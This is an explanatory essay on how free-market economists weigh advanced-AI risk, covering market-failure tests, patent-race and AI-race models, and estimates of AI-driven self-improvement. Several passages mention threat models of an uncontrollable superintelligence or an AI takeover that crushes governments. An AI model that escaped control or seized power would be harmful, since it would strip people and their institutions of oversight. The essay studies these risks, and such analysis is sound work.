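# How free-market economists assess the risks of advanced AI and the competitive pressure toward capability

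## Who are the free-market economists, and how do they judge a risk?

Free-market economists presume that voluntary exchange works well, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who wants the government to intervene. Advanced AI challenges that presumption more than most subjects do. A handful of companies compete to build frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time. Many AI researchers think this competition raises capability (what a system can do) faster than anyone learns to make it safe, and some writers fear that an economy full of capable machines could leave people poor or powerless even if nothing malfunctions. Free-market economists disagree about whether AI is an exception to their usual support for competition.

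### The people

Tyler Cowen, Alex Tabarrok, Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan have all taught at George Mason University in Virginia. Cowen and Tabarrok run the blog Marginal Revolution and wrote an introductory textbook together. Cowen is an optimist by temperament, and in February 2026 he was the guest on The Washington Post's *An economist explains why he's still 'bullish on America'*. He likes to ask people who predict an AI catastrophe why they don't short the market. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Shapira takes up that question from the perspective of people who predict a catastrophe.

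Caplan mostly contributes a general attitude to disasters. On the 80,000 Hours podcast he argued that earthquake codes shouldn't be so strict that no building ever collapses, because housing would then be astronomically expensive. By that reasoning, the right number of collapsed houses is above zero. He wasn't talking about AI there, and the argument applies only to disasters that leave survivors to rebuild.

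John Cochrane is a senior fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution and writes a blog called The Grumpy Economist. James Miller teaches at Smith College, has a doctorate in economics from the University of Chicago, and wrote a free-market microeconomics textbook. He introduces himself in *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* with "I loved markets", but he now thinks that markets are probably leading people to build a superintelligence (an AI far smarter than any human) that nobody can control. In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, Miller (2023) cautiously put humanity's chance of survival at between ten and forty percent.

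They also disagree about how large the change will be. Cochrane told Ryan Bourne, on a Cato Institute podcast in July 2026, that he hopes AI will be one of the defining technologies of the age, as the steam engine was in the 1830s. But he pointed out that long-run American growth has stayed near 2 percent a year, reaching perhaps 3.5 percent in good stretches, and that no invention so far has produced 10 or 15 percent. Hanson's forecast is far more radical. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, written by a critic, quotes him as expecting that, if past trends continue, the world economy will go through a transition some time in the next few centuries and may then double every few months, compared with about every fifteen years now. Yet Hanson is much calmer than Miller about where this leads. His most likely scenario, in Marginal Revolution's *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023), "looks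 like lawful capitalism".

Much of the formal theory in this debate comes from scholars who are not free-market advocates, including Charles Jones, Pascual Restrepo and Ethan Bueno de Mesquita. These three built several of the models that people on all sides now use. Whether their results hold depends on the models' assumptions.

### "We Must Act Now"

A public quarrel in the summer of 2026 showed how much free-market economists disagree about AI. On 13 July, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham published a short, three-point statement. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced it with more than 200 signatures, including sixteen from Nobel laureates. The signers hold that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. They think this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and far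 more quickly, and that it could bring large-scale job displacement as well as major gains in living standards. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to understand the economics and build the institutions that would "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

Two days later the list was approaching 2,000 names, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). It included Paul Krugman from the political left and Cowen from the right. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, reported that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic had also signed. Tabarrok apparently signed too, according to *This is something* by David Henderson, himself a free-market economist. Henderson was "somewhat disappointed" in Cowen and more so in Tabarrok, whom he regards as more market-minded.

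Cochrane's reply on X began "You must be kidding". He granted that AI might have big effects and carry risks, but he couldn't accept that policymakers should act before they had any idea what they were doing. Henderson agreed with the first two points of the statement but objected to the word "steer", which sounded to him a lot like government control.

How much does Cowen's signature tell us about his views? Not a great deal, I'd say the wording suggests. 

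Axios observed that the organisers won such broad agreement by keeping the text tight and vague, and a person could sign it for the sake of the research alone. Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist and Nobel laureate, signed for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks pursuing artificial general intelligence (a system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work) is an agenda for displacing workers, and he wants AI redirected. By his own account, quoted on Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, he also helped revise the text.

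Smith refused to sign, as did some others who are clearly not libertarians. Brad DeLong, who served in Bill Clinton's Treasury, wrote in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* that the fuzzy wording looked like a "marketing funnel for one faction's agenda". Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's co-author and friend, edited the statement in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*. He kept the urgent call for research but replaced the part about steering with a call to build the capabilities to respond quickly when problems arise. His edit gets close to the real disagreement, which is whether to act before or after harm is visible.

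Tabarrok's *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), a Marginal Revolution post, appeared two months later, on 19 September. Apart from a line of introduction, it consists of a quotation from Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist. Aaronson writes that the Singularity, the point at which machine-driven progress outruns human control or understanding, has already started, though "wildly unevenly distributed". His test is whether the past few weeks' news, sent back twenty years, would have looked like the beginning. He also concedes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that superhuman AI could kill everyone, was right about the greatest challenge of our lifetimes. Tabarrok added no opinion, so the post is evidence of what he thought his readers should see, but not that he shares Aaronson's alarm.

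### The three-step test

Cochrane complained that the signers had skipped their own profession's method. On the Cato Institute podcast, he said roughly that economists start by presuming that markets work, and that someone who wants a regulation should document a market failure, show how the regulation could fix it, and then consider how regulation itself fails and how to avoid repeating those failures.

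The first welfare theorem supports the presumption. It applies to an economy in which everything people care about has an owner and a price, and no buyer or seller is big enough to move prices. Trade in such an economy leads to an efficient outcome, meaning that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

The proof is short, at least for an economy that only trades a fixed stock of goods. Suppose another way of dividing those goods made one person better off and nobody worse off. At current prices, that person's new bundle must cost more than she can afford, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least what they spend now, as long as people always want a little more of something. Together, the new bundles would then cost more than all the goods in the economy are worth, which is impossible because they contain the same goods.

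Efficiency is a modest standard, though. An economy in which one family owns nearly everything can meet it.

A market failure is a case in which voluntary exchange fails to capture gains that some feasible arrangement could. The usual cause is an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is missing from its price. Miller teaches the idea with a noisy bakery. In a variation with a smoky oven and invented numbers, the first batch of bread each day earns $100 in profit, and each further batch earns $20 less than the one before. The smoke from each batch does $50 of harm to the neighbours.

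| Batches a day | Bakery's profit | Harm to neighbours | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| 2 | $180 | $100 | $80 |
| 3 | $240 | $150 | $90 |
| 4 | $280 | $200 | $80 |
| 5 | $300 | $250 | $50 |

With no ban or tax, the baker bakes five batches, because the fifth still earns him $20. Three would be best overall. Banning smoke would be worse than doing nothing, which illustrates Caplan's point about earthquakes. A tax of $50 a batch would lead the baker to stop at three, since the fourth earns him only $40.

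But the neighbours may not need a tax. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can bargain their way out of an externality if the rights are clear and bargaining costs little. Suppose the baker has the right to make smoke. The neighbours would pay him up to $50 to stop a batch, which is enough for him to give up the fifth and fourth batches but not the third, which is worth $60 to him. If the neighbours instead have a right to clean air, he would have to pay them $50 a batch, which is worthwhile for the first three but not the fourth. He bakes three batches either way. The legal right determines who pays whom, but it doesn't change the amount of smoke if the sums are small next to people's incomes.

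Bargaining gets harder as more people are involved. If the same smoke is spread over 1,000 households, each loses five cents a batch. To get from five batches down to three, they would have to raise at least $60 a day, or six cents each, and every household would do better to let the others pay. Clean air is a public good because one person's breathing leaves no less for others, and nobody can exclude a household that didn't contribute. Miller extends the problem from the street to the city, where even imperfect governments have cleaned up the air, and then to the whole planet, where no government has the authority to act. He places the risk from AI at the planetary level.

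A commenter on Miller's essay applied Coase's argument to AI and found another obstacle. A bargain has value only while someone can enforce it, and an AI takeover could crush the governments that enforce it. Miller agreed that property rights aren't strong enough for such bargaining to work.

Regulation can fail even when the market failure is real. The $50 tax works because the official who sets it knows the harm. If she thinks the harm is $90 and taxes accordingly, the baker stops at one batch and the net gain is $50, the same as with no tax. If she thinks it is $110, he shuts down and the town is worse off than with no tax. Both mistakes come from ignorance alone, and the baker may also lobby for a rule that keeps out a second bakery. Cochrane thinks governments mostly slow new technology down to protect somebody.

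The test's weak spot is timing. Smoke does a little visible harm at a time, so a town can correct its mistakes. Cochrane wants to treat AI the same way and react to problems if and when they occur. Korinek replied in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's release that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have a few years to adapt to AI, and that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". For harms that people can't undo, Korinek's argument is stronger. But the test doesn't strictly require anyone to wait for damage, because an economist can document a market failure from the structure of the incentives. Miller does so when he argues that AI firms collect the profits while everyone on Earth bears the risk. Cochrane's charge that nobody has named the market failure is a fair criticism of the statement, which dwells on jobs, but a much less fair one of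 the wider debate.

### Three claims

People who argue about AI and markets often run together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that competition speeds up capability. Fortune (2026) described the leading AI companies as competing fiercely and under enormous commercial pressure to build larger and more capable models. Miller argues that a firm that slows down risks being overtaken. On its own, this isn't a market failure, since competition is supposed to improve products quickly. Cochrane welcomes the rivalry between countries because it discourages governments from switching the technology off.

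Another claim is that developing AI faster makes it less safe. This depends on some further condition, such as harm to outsiders that the firm doesn't pay for, or customers who can't tell a careful product from a careless one. Where customers can tell, and the harm would fall on them, competition might improve safety along with the product's other qualities. Hanson expects law and competition together to push suppliers toward well-behaved AI.

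The last is that markets can disempower people even when AI systems work as designed. Disempowerment here means that people permanently lose their income, their influence over institutions, or their ability to change course. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer rather than an economist, argues this in *Extinction-level capitalism*. He expects AI to corrode liberal democracy by concentrating capital, without any malfunction or malign actor, even while material living standards improve. The welfare theorem does not rule this out, because an efficient economy can leave most people owning almost nothing. An economist who applies the three-step test might find no wasted gains and judge the outcome sound. To object, she would have to count the loss of political influence as an unpriced harm, or care about who owns what for its own sake.

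A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. Smith sees a very severe security threat from AI and wants action on it, but he suspects the best policy on its economic effects may be to do nothing. Slowing the race would not rule out disempowerment, because a careful monopolist under no pressure from rivals could still end up owning most of the economy.

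## Does competition speed up AI capability?

Economists have argued since the 1940s about whether competition makes companies innovate faster, though many people in the AI debate take it for granted that it does. The answer depends on what a company already sells, how close its rivals are, and when it has to pay for its research.

### Monopolists, challengers and patent races

Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that big firms with market power do the most to drive progress. Research is expensive and often fails, and a company won't invest in it if it expects rivals to copy its discovery before it can earn the money back.

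Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less incentive to innovate than a firm facing competition. Suppose a monopolist earns $60 million a year from its current product, and a better one would earn $100 million. The monopolist gains only $40 million a year by inventing the better product, because the new sales replace the old ones. An outsider with nothing to replace gains the whole $100 million. Economists call this the replacement effect.

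But Arrow's monopolist faces no risk that someone else will innovate first. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery added that risk in 1982. Suppose an outsider who innovates first would earn $50 million and cut the monopolist's profit from $100 million to $20 million. Winning is then worth $50 million to the outsider but $80 million to the monopolist, which would keep the whole market instead of sharing it. A monopolist's reasons to innovate are weak when it feels safe but may be stronger than anyone else's when it feels threatened.

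Google's record fits this fairly well. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), Google invented the key technologies behind modern AI, failed to see ChatGPT coming, and then put a massive effort into its own Gemini models. A chatbot competes with the search page that earns Google its money, so Arrow would have expected the slow start. But many large companies are slow for more ordinary reasons, which may also explain Google's delay.

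In 2005, Philippe Aghion and four co-authors reconciled Schumpeter's and Arrow's views using data on British companies from 1973 to 1994. They compared profit margins in each industry with the patents its firms took out, giving more weight to patents that later inventors cited. They found that innovation followed an inverted U, rising as competition increased from a low level, then peaking and falling. They explained this pattern by the distance between rivals. When two firms are level, fierce competition makes staying level unprofitable, so each innovates to get ahead. When one firm is far ahead, fierce competition shrinks the profit a laggard could make by catching up, so the laggard tries less hard.

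OpenAI and Anthropic appear evenly matched. Second Thoughts judged the contest between them too close to call in the second quarter of 2026, and said that Google, Meta and xAI, the three other companies able to spend billions on a frontier model, were getting poor results for their money. On Aghion's account, the two leaders have strong reason to push hard, and the other three might be discouraged.

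A patent race is a model in which rivals spend money to be first to an innovation and the winner takes most of the reward. The model can apply to AI labs, even though they don't depend much on patents, because it only requires a prize for arriving first. In Glenn Loury's version (1979), each firm pays for its research once, at the start. The more it pays, the higher its hazard rate, which is the chance per year that it succeeds, given that nobody has succeeded yet. Each new rival lowers everyone else's chance of winning, so each firm spends less.

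In 1980, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption, so that firms pay year by year and stop when one of them wins. With that change, each firm spends *more* as rivals join. A firm that doesn't win this year can still win later, but that chance isn't worth much in a crowded race, so winning now matters more.

The table shows both versions with invented numbers. The prize is 100, the discount rate is 5 percent a year, and a lab has to quadruple its spending to double its hazard rate. Research costs are set so that, with five labs, each lab chooses a hazard rate of 0.1 in either version.

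| Labs in the race | Loury: each lab's one-off spending | Loury: expected wait | Lee and Wilde: each lab's yearly spending | Lee and Wilde: expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.2 | 3.9 years | 3.2 | 5.9 years |
| 5 | 7.4 | 2.0 years | 4.5 | 2.0 years |
| 10 | 4.2 | 1.3 years | 5.0 | 0.9 years |

In both versions of the model, a new competitor brings the invention forward. We can't tell from these models whether it also makes OpenAI spend more, because AI labs have both large upfront costs, such as data centres, and running costs, such as salaries, electricity and rented chips. The prediction of earlier invention relies heavily on the assumption that each lab's luck is independent of the others'. If all the labs are trying the same idea, a sixth attempt adds less than the models imply.

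Extra effort may also speed up progress less than one would expect. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds on Loury and adds a danger that all the labs share (discussed in the next section). In his illustrative calibration, halving the share of compute (processing power) that goes to capability research delays the finish from 18 months to only 22.1. The delay is short because the stock of chips keeps growing. If rivalry is also why the stock grows so fast, its effect is larger than this comparison suggests.

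### Can there be too many labs?

Getting an invention sooner is good, but it may not be worth the price. Suppose five labs are racing for a prize worth 100, each with a hazard rate of 0.1 a year, and the discount rate is again 5 percent. For now, suppose the prize is also everything that society gains from the invention. The value today of an invention that will arrive at some uncertain date is the prize multiplied by

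combined hazard rate ÷ (combined hazard rate + discount rate).

With five labs, that comes to 100 × 0.5 ÷ 0.55, or 90.9. A sixth lab raises it to 100 × 0.6 ÷ 0.65, or 92.3. Society gains 1.4 from having the invention a little earlier.

The sixth lab has a one in six chance of winning, so its expected share is 15.4. Only 1.4 of this is new value. The other 14.0 comes from the five existing labs, which each lose 2.8. Economists call this business stealing. On these numbers, too many labs enter if running a lab costs 10, because the sixth lab's founders will go ahead even though society will be worse off by 8.6.

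The result reverses when other people share in the benefits, and too few labs enter. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured only about 2.2 percent of the social value of their innovations since the Second World War. Customers got nearly all the rest through lower prices and better products. If the prize of 100 is 2.2 percent of the total, the invention is worth about 4,545 to society, and getting it slightly earlier is worth about 64. The sixth lab still expects to receive 15.4. If it costs 30 to run, nobody will found it, even though society would gain 34 on balance.

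The main free-market argument for speed is that a race to build more capable AI may be too slow for everyone else even if it looks wasteful to the competitors.

In this model, the two errors cancel when the innovators' share of the value equals the discount rate divided by the sum of the discount rate and the combined hazard rate of the labs already racing. That is 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9 percent. There are too many labs if they keep more than this share and too few if they keep less. Nordhaus's figure is well below 9 percent, which would mean too few labs.

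The break-even share is lower, however, when the breakthrough is close. Suppose each lab has a hazard rate of 0.5. The five labs then expect to wait less than five months, and a sixth would bring the expected date forward by about three and a half weeks. The break-even share falls to 2.0 percent, slightly below Nordhaus's 2.2. The sixth lab expects to gain 16.4 but adds only 14.6, so there is slightly too much entry even with enormous spillovers. The free-market defence is strongest for inventions that would otherwise be a long way off, and it weakens when several labs are about to reach the same result anyway.

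However, every AI model builds on the last, so a race for a single prize describes AI poorly. In 1992 Aghion and Peter Howitt modelled an endless series of such races. Each winner takes the previous winner's profits but also produces knowledge that all later researchers use for free. They found that growth can be too fast or too slow, depending on which effect is bigger. In a 2013 paper, Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen measured both effects for American companies. Knowledge spillovers were larger, and the return on research was at least twice as high for society as for the company.

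None of these estimates is about frontier AI. The closest thing is a 2026 study in which Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors offered people money to give up AI chatbots for a while. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports the study's finding that the benefit to users substantially exceeds the firms' revenue. That supports the defence of speed, but the study measured the total benefit users get from chatbots, not how much one more lab adds. It also leaves out harm to bystanders, which would count against speed.

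### How fierce is the rivalry?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder, citing Epoch's count, reported that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, that the lead has changed hands 17 times since then, and that the median model has held it for about seven weeks.

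These numbers exaggerate the turnover somewhat. They track models rather than companies, so the move from OpenAI's o3 to OpenAI's o3-pro on Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models counts as a change of leader. Some leads are also within the margin of error. Epoch scored Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 and o3 at 147.1, with overlapping ranges.

Followers aren't far behind either. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been four months behind the best closed models on average since January 2026. That is slightly more than the three months Epoch AI had found in October 2025. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

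Prices have also fallen sharply. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 reports that a million tokens (word fragments) from a model that matched GPT-3.5 on a standard knowledge test cost $20 in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. Some of this drop would probably have happened without competition, because chips and software got cheaper to run over the same period, and even a monopolist cuts its price when its costs fall. How far it cuts depends on how its customers respond to price. In the textbook case of straight-line demand, it passes on half the saving. If instead a 1 percent price cut always wins the same percentage of extra sales, the monopolist's price falls in proportion to its costs.

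After first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of that money pays for ordinary cloud computing.

In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, Brad DeLong wrote that if the top model's edge has really shrunk from 26 percent to 6 percent, the market is no longer winner-take-all. By Schumpeter's reasoning, investment should then dry up. Yet companies are spending heavily on short leads, so investors must expect either that the market will be big enough to reward several firms or that someone's lead will eventually last.

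The rivalry is real, but it is harder to show that it causes fast progress. The causation could run backwards, because if every lab is improving quickly for some other reason, no model will stay on top for long. Another obvious common cause is the world's supply of AI computing capacity, which has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, by Second Thoughts' estimate.

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, two months after GPT-4 lost the lead. That timing is consistent with competition speeding up progress, but Epoch points out that the acceleration also roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and with a growing emphasis on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning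 models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Google had a reasoning model at the top of the index about six months after OpenAI released the first one. Rivalry may well explain why the technique spread so fast, but nobody knows whether OpenAI would have found it later without rivals.

GPT-4 is the closest thing to a test. It remained the leading model for a year while OpenAI had no close competitor, which is what Arrow would predict. But this is only one case, and a lab might need a year to build a successor under any market structure.

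### Does more money still buy progress?

Competition affects the pace of AI mostly by raising spending, so its effect depends on how much capability another billion dollars buys. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that research productivity was falling sharply in almost every area they studied, while the number of researchers was rising. Chipmakers, for instance, need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the density of their chips every two years.

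EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, however, describes a study by Teresa Fort and co-authors that followed American firms for more than four decades and found that they were getting, if anything, more ideas per dollar of research. Their measure of ideas relies on patents, while Bloom and his co-authors looked at outcomes such as chip density, so the two teams may be measuring different things.

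In 2026, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas applied the question to AI. According to Noahpinion's summary, they found that progress has accelerated but each unit of it has cost more than the last. For example, a lab that triples its spending and raises its yearly gain from 10 points to 14 is moving faster but paying more than twice as much per point. Garicano and Imas also estimated a model of AI that improves AI, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

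Steeply diminishing returns also affect the entry problem, because an additional lab then brings the next advance only slightly closer but still takes customers from the others. Business stealing therefore makes up a larger part of the race.

Running more copies of a model is another kind of spending, and it seems to have the same problem. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, by the futurist Ramez Naam, reviews experiments in which many AI agents work in parallel. Naam concludes that extra agents get through a set of problems faster but help much less with harder ones. He admits there is less experimental data than he would like.

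### AI that improves AI

All of this could change if AI does the research. A better model would then help build the next one, and the gains might outweigh the diminishing returns. People call this recursive self-improvement, but they use the phrase for anything from a programmer with an AI assistant to an AI that designs its successor alone. Tom Cunningham, one of the four economists behind the "We Must Act Now" statement, and eight co-authors avoid the phrase and ask when progress would become a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay the same.

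Their answer is a product of three numbers, which has to be greater than one.

- How much does algorithmic efficiency improve when research effort grows? (Efficiency here means getting the same capability from less training compute.) Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues put this number at 1.
- How much does capability improve when efficiency does? They take about 6.5 from the relation between computing power and scores on Epoch's index.
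- How much does research effort grow when models get one index point better? Almost no direct evidence exists.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, but it is unknown how much switching to it would raise the productivity of Anthropic's research as a whole. The acceleration would sustain itself if the gain were 15 percent or more, since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about one.

As a rough check, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI had made them four times as productive. Models had gained about 16 index points since early 2025, when AI was of little measurable help. Fourfold growth over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, which is below the threshold, and they think the engineers' figure is very likely too high.

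I find this less reassuring than it looks, because 9 percent is an average over the whole period. If most of the gain came in the last eight points, the recent figure would be nearly twice as high and above the threshold. The researchers think the figure is rising, and cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, two of them called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

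Progress can also speed up a lot without crossing the threshold. At 9 percent, extra research effort that would have raised efficiency by 1 percent on its own also produces better models, whose research adds about another 0.56 percent. That gain leads to a further 0.3 percent, and so on, until the total settles at about 2.3 percent, more than double the original effect. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws the same distinction using a different model and adds that a system can enter the self-amplifying regime before any acceleration is visible.

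Naam calculated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham's figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough. The difference between these two careful estimates mostly shows how little anyone outside the labs can measure.

Bottlenecks are the main reason to expect gains from AI-assisted research to fizzle out. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on any field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how well it performs them, and how much the remaining tasks slow progress. Cunningham and his co-authors give the example of training a model through two processes that use equal amounts of compute, only one of which AI can improve. Even if that process comes to need no compute, efficiency only doubles. Cunningham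 and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to orchard robots that pick the low-hanging fruit.

In a second loop, better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, which make better models. Cunningham and his co-authors say this is obviously happening already, although investors still supply most of the labs' budgets. The loop could slow for reasons unrelated to algorithms. For example, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

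The best evidence on what is happening inside a lab came out on 5 November 2026, after METR had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with access to staff, unreleased test scores and data on compute. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and it guessed that AI's own contribution explained about 80 percent of the acceleration. These findings fit poorly with a simple account in which rivals speed up by outspending each other, though rivalry could still be why Anthropic put its models to work on research so quickly.

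Employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. The article also reports METR's warnings that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended this in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He may be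 right, but without that evidence outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

Robin Hanson questions the result in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He lists other possible explanations: a one-time jump, saturated benchmarks, labs tuning their models to the metrics, or a shift of compute towards reinforcement learning. Even if the gains are real, he thinks they are mostly in mathematics and coding, which wouldn't remake the economy soon. He adds that AI firms' revenue has levelled off far below what would justify their spending. This claim is hard to reconcile with the roughly threefold annual growth that Cunningham and his co-authors cite. His point about mathematics and coding is stronger, and they similarly warn that AI might speed up its own development without improving much at messier work.

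If the loop is real, being ahead helps a lab move faster, so even a small lead becomes more valuable and labs have more reason to spend on getting one. One lab might eventually pull away for good. The quick turnover on Epoch's index suggests that this hasn't happened yet, but the index covers only released models. METR's estimate was higher than Anthropic's earlier figure of 1.7 because it included unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that the acceleration shows up only when one counts these internal models. A lab could therefore build a long lead in private while the public ranking still changed every seven weeks.

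## Does competition make AI firms neglect safety?

More intense competition doesn't necessarily make firms more careless. Carmakers have competed for a century, and cars have become both faster and safer. Anyone who thinks AI is different has to explain why a firm would skimp on safety when the resulting disaster could destroy it.

In Marginal Revolution's *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (April 2023), Tyler Cowen asked GPT-4 for the leading refereed paper that used a formal model or calibration to show that the risk from AGI is fairly high. GPT-4 named a report on malicious uses of AI and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, neither of which met his conditions. Cowen complained that people who ought to know hadn't given him an example either. He argued that if the chance of catastrophe is 99 percent, or even 30 percent, surely someone can model the basic mechanics. He added that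 the lack of a paper didn't make claims of high risk wrong.

Cowen repeated the challenge on the EconTalk podcast, where he contrasted AI risk with climate change and COVID, which have models that people can inspect and criticise. The forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* linked to a prediction market on whether he would publicly acknowledge such a model by 15 October 2023.

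Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman circulated a formal model of an AI race in 2013 and published it in a journal in 2016. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how careful to be. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The more careful the winner was, the more likely its AI is to be safe. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, the main result is that each team can rationally cut its own safety to win, even though this makes a calamity likely, in which case nobody wins. More teams, or more enmity between them, can add to the danger. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled the race as an all-pay contest, in which every team bears its costs whether or not it wins.

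These papers don't really provide what Cowen wanted, which was a demonstration that the danger is high. A race model assumes some danger and is used to test whether rivalry makes it worse. It can show that five labs are more dangerous than two without showing that two are dangerous. The same is true of economists' newer models.

### A small race

An invented example illustrates the basic mechanism. Each of *n* firms splits one unit of effort, putting *x* into speed and 1 − *x* into safety. A firm's chance of winning is proportional to its speed. The winner causes a disaster with probability *x*, and collects a prize worth *V* if there is no disaster. If there is a disaster, every firm loses *L*, no matter who caused it.

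Suppose all the firms are equally fast and one of them considers going slightly faster. It would take some of its rivals' chance of winning, which is worth (*n* − 1)(1 − *x*)*V* ÷ *n*²*x* per unit of extra speed. But it already wins with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the extra speed makes it likelier to lose the prize and suffer *L* as well. That costs (*V* + *L*) ÷ *n*. The firms stop speeding up when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

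*x* = (*n* − 1) ÷ (*n* − 1 + *n*(1 + *L*/*V*)).

Since *x* is also the chance that the winner causes a disaster, the formula gives the risk directly.

| Number of firms | Risk if *L* = 0 | Risk if *L* = *V* | Risk if *L* = 9*V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 20% | 5% |
| 3 | 40% | 25% | 6% |
| 5 | 44% | 29% | 7% |
| No limit | 50% | 33% | 9% |

Most of the increase in risk comes from adding a second firm. When *L* = *V*, going from one firm to two adds 20 points of risk, and going from two to five adds another nine.

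The firms may race even when they all expect to lose by it. If *V* and *L* are both $100, each firm expects to gain $20 in a race of two, break even in a race of three, and lose $14 in a race of five. Yet none of the five wants to quit, because a firm that quit would still be exposed to a disaster caused by the other four and would expect to lose $27.

Part of this comes from the assumption that everyone shares the loss, so a firm can't protect itself by losing the race. If only the firm that caused the disaster lost *L*, the risk would be 17 percent with two firms and 22 percent with five.

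The zero in the top row comes from assuming that a lone firm doesn't mind waiting. With no rival, it wins at any speed, so it goes as slowly as possible. The example also assumes that a firm can go faster only by cutting safety, and that customers and investors reward only speed. *L* includes only the firm's own loss, not the harm to everyone else.

### Splitting the industry

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study a richer version of this trade-off. In their model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival. The firms believe being first is enormously valuable, and doom hurts all of them, whichever firm causes it.

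If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so the industry moves faster and spends less on safety. AGI comes sooner and is more likely to lead to doom. The extra speed is partly business stealing, as in an ordinary patent race, but here it also uses up resources that would have made the technology safer.

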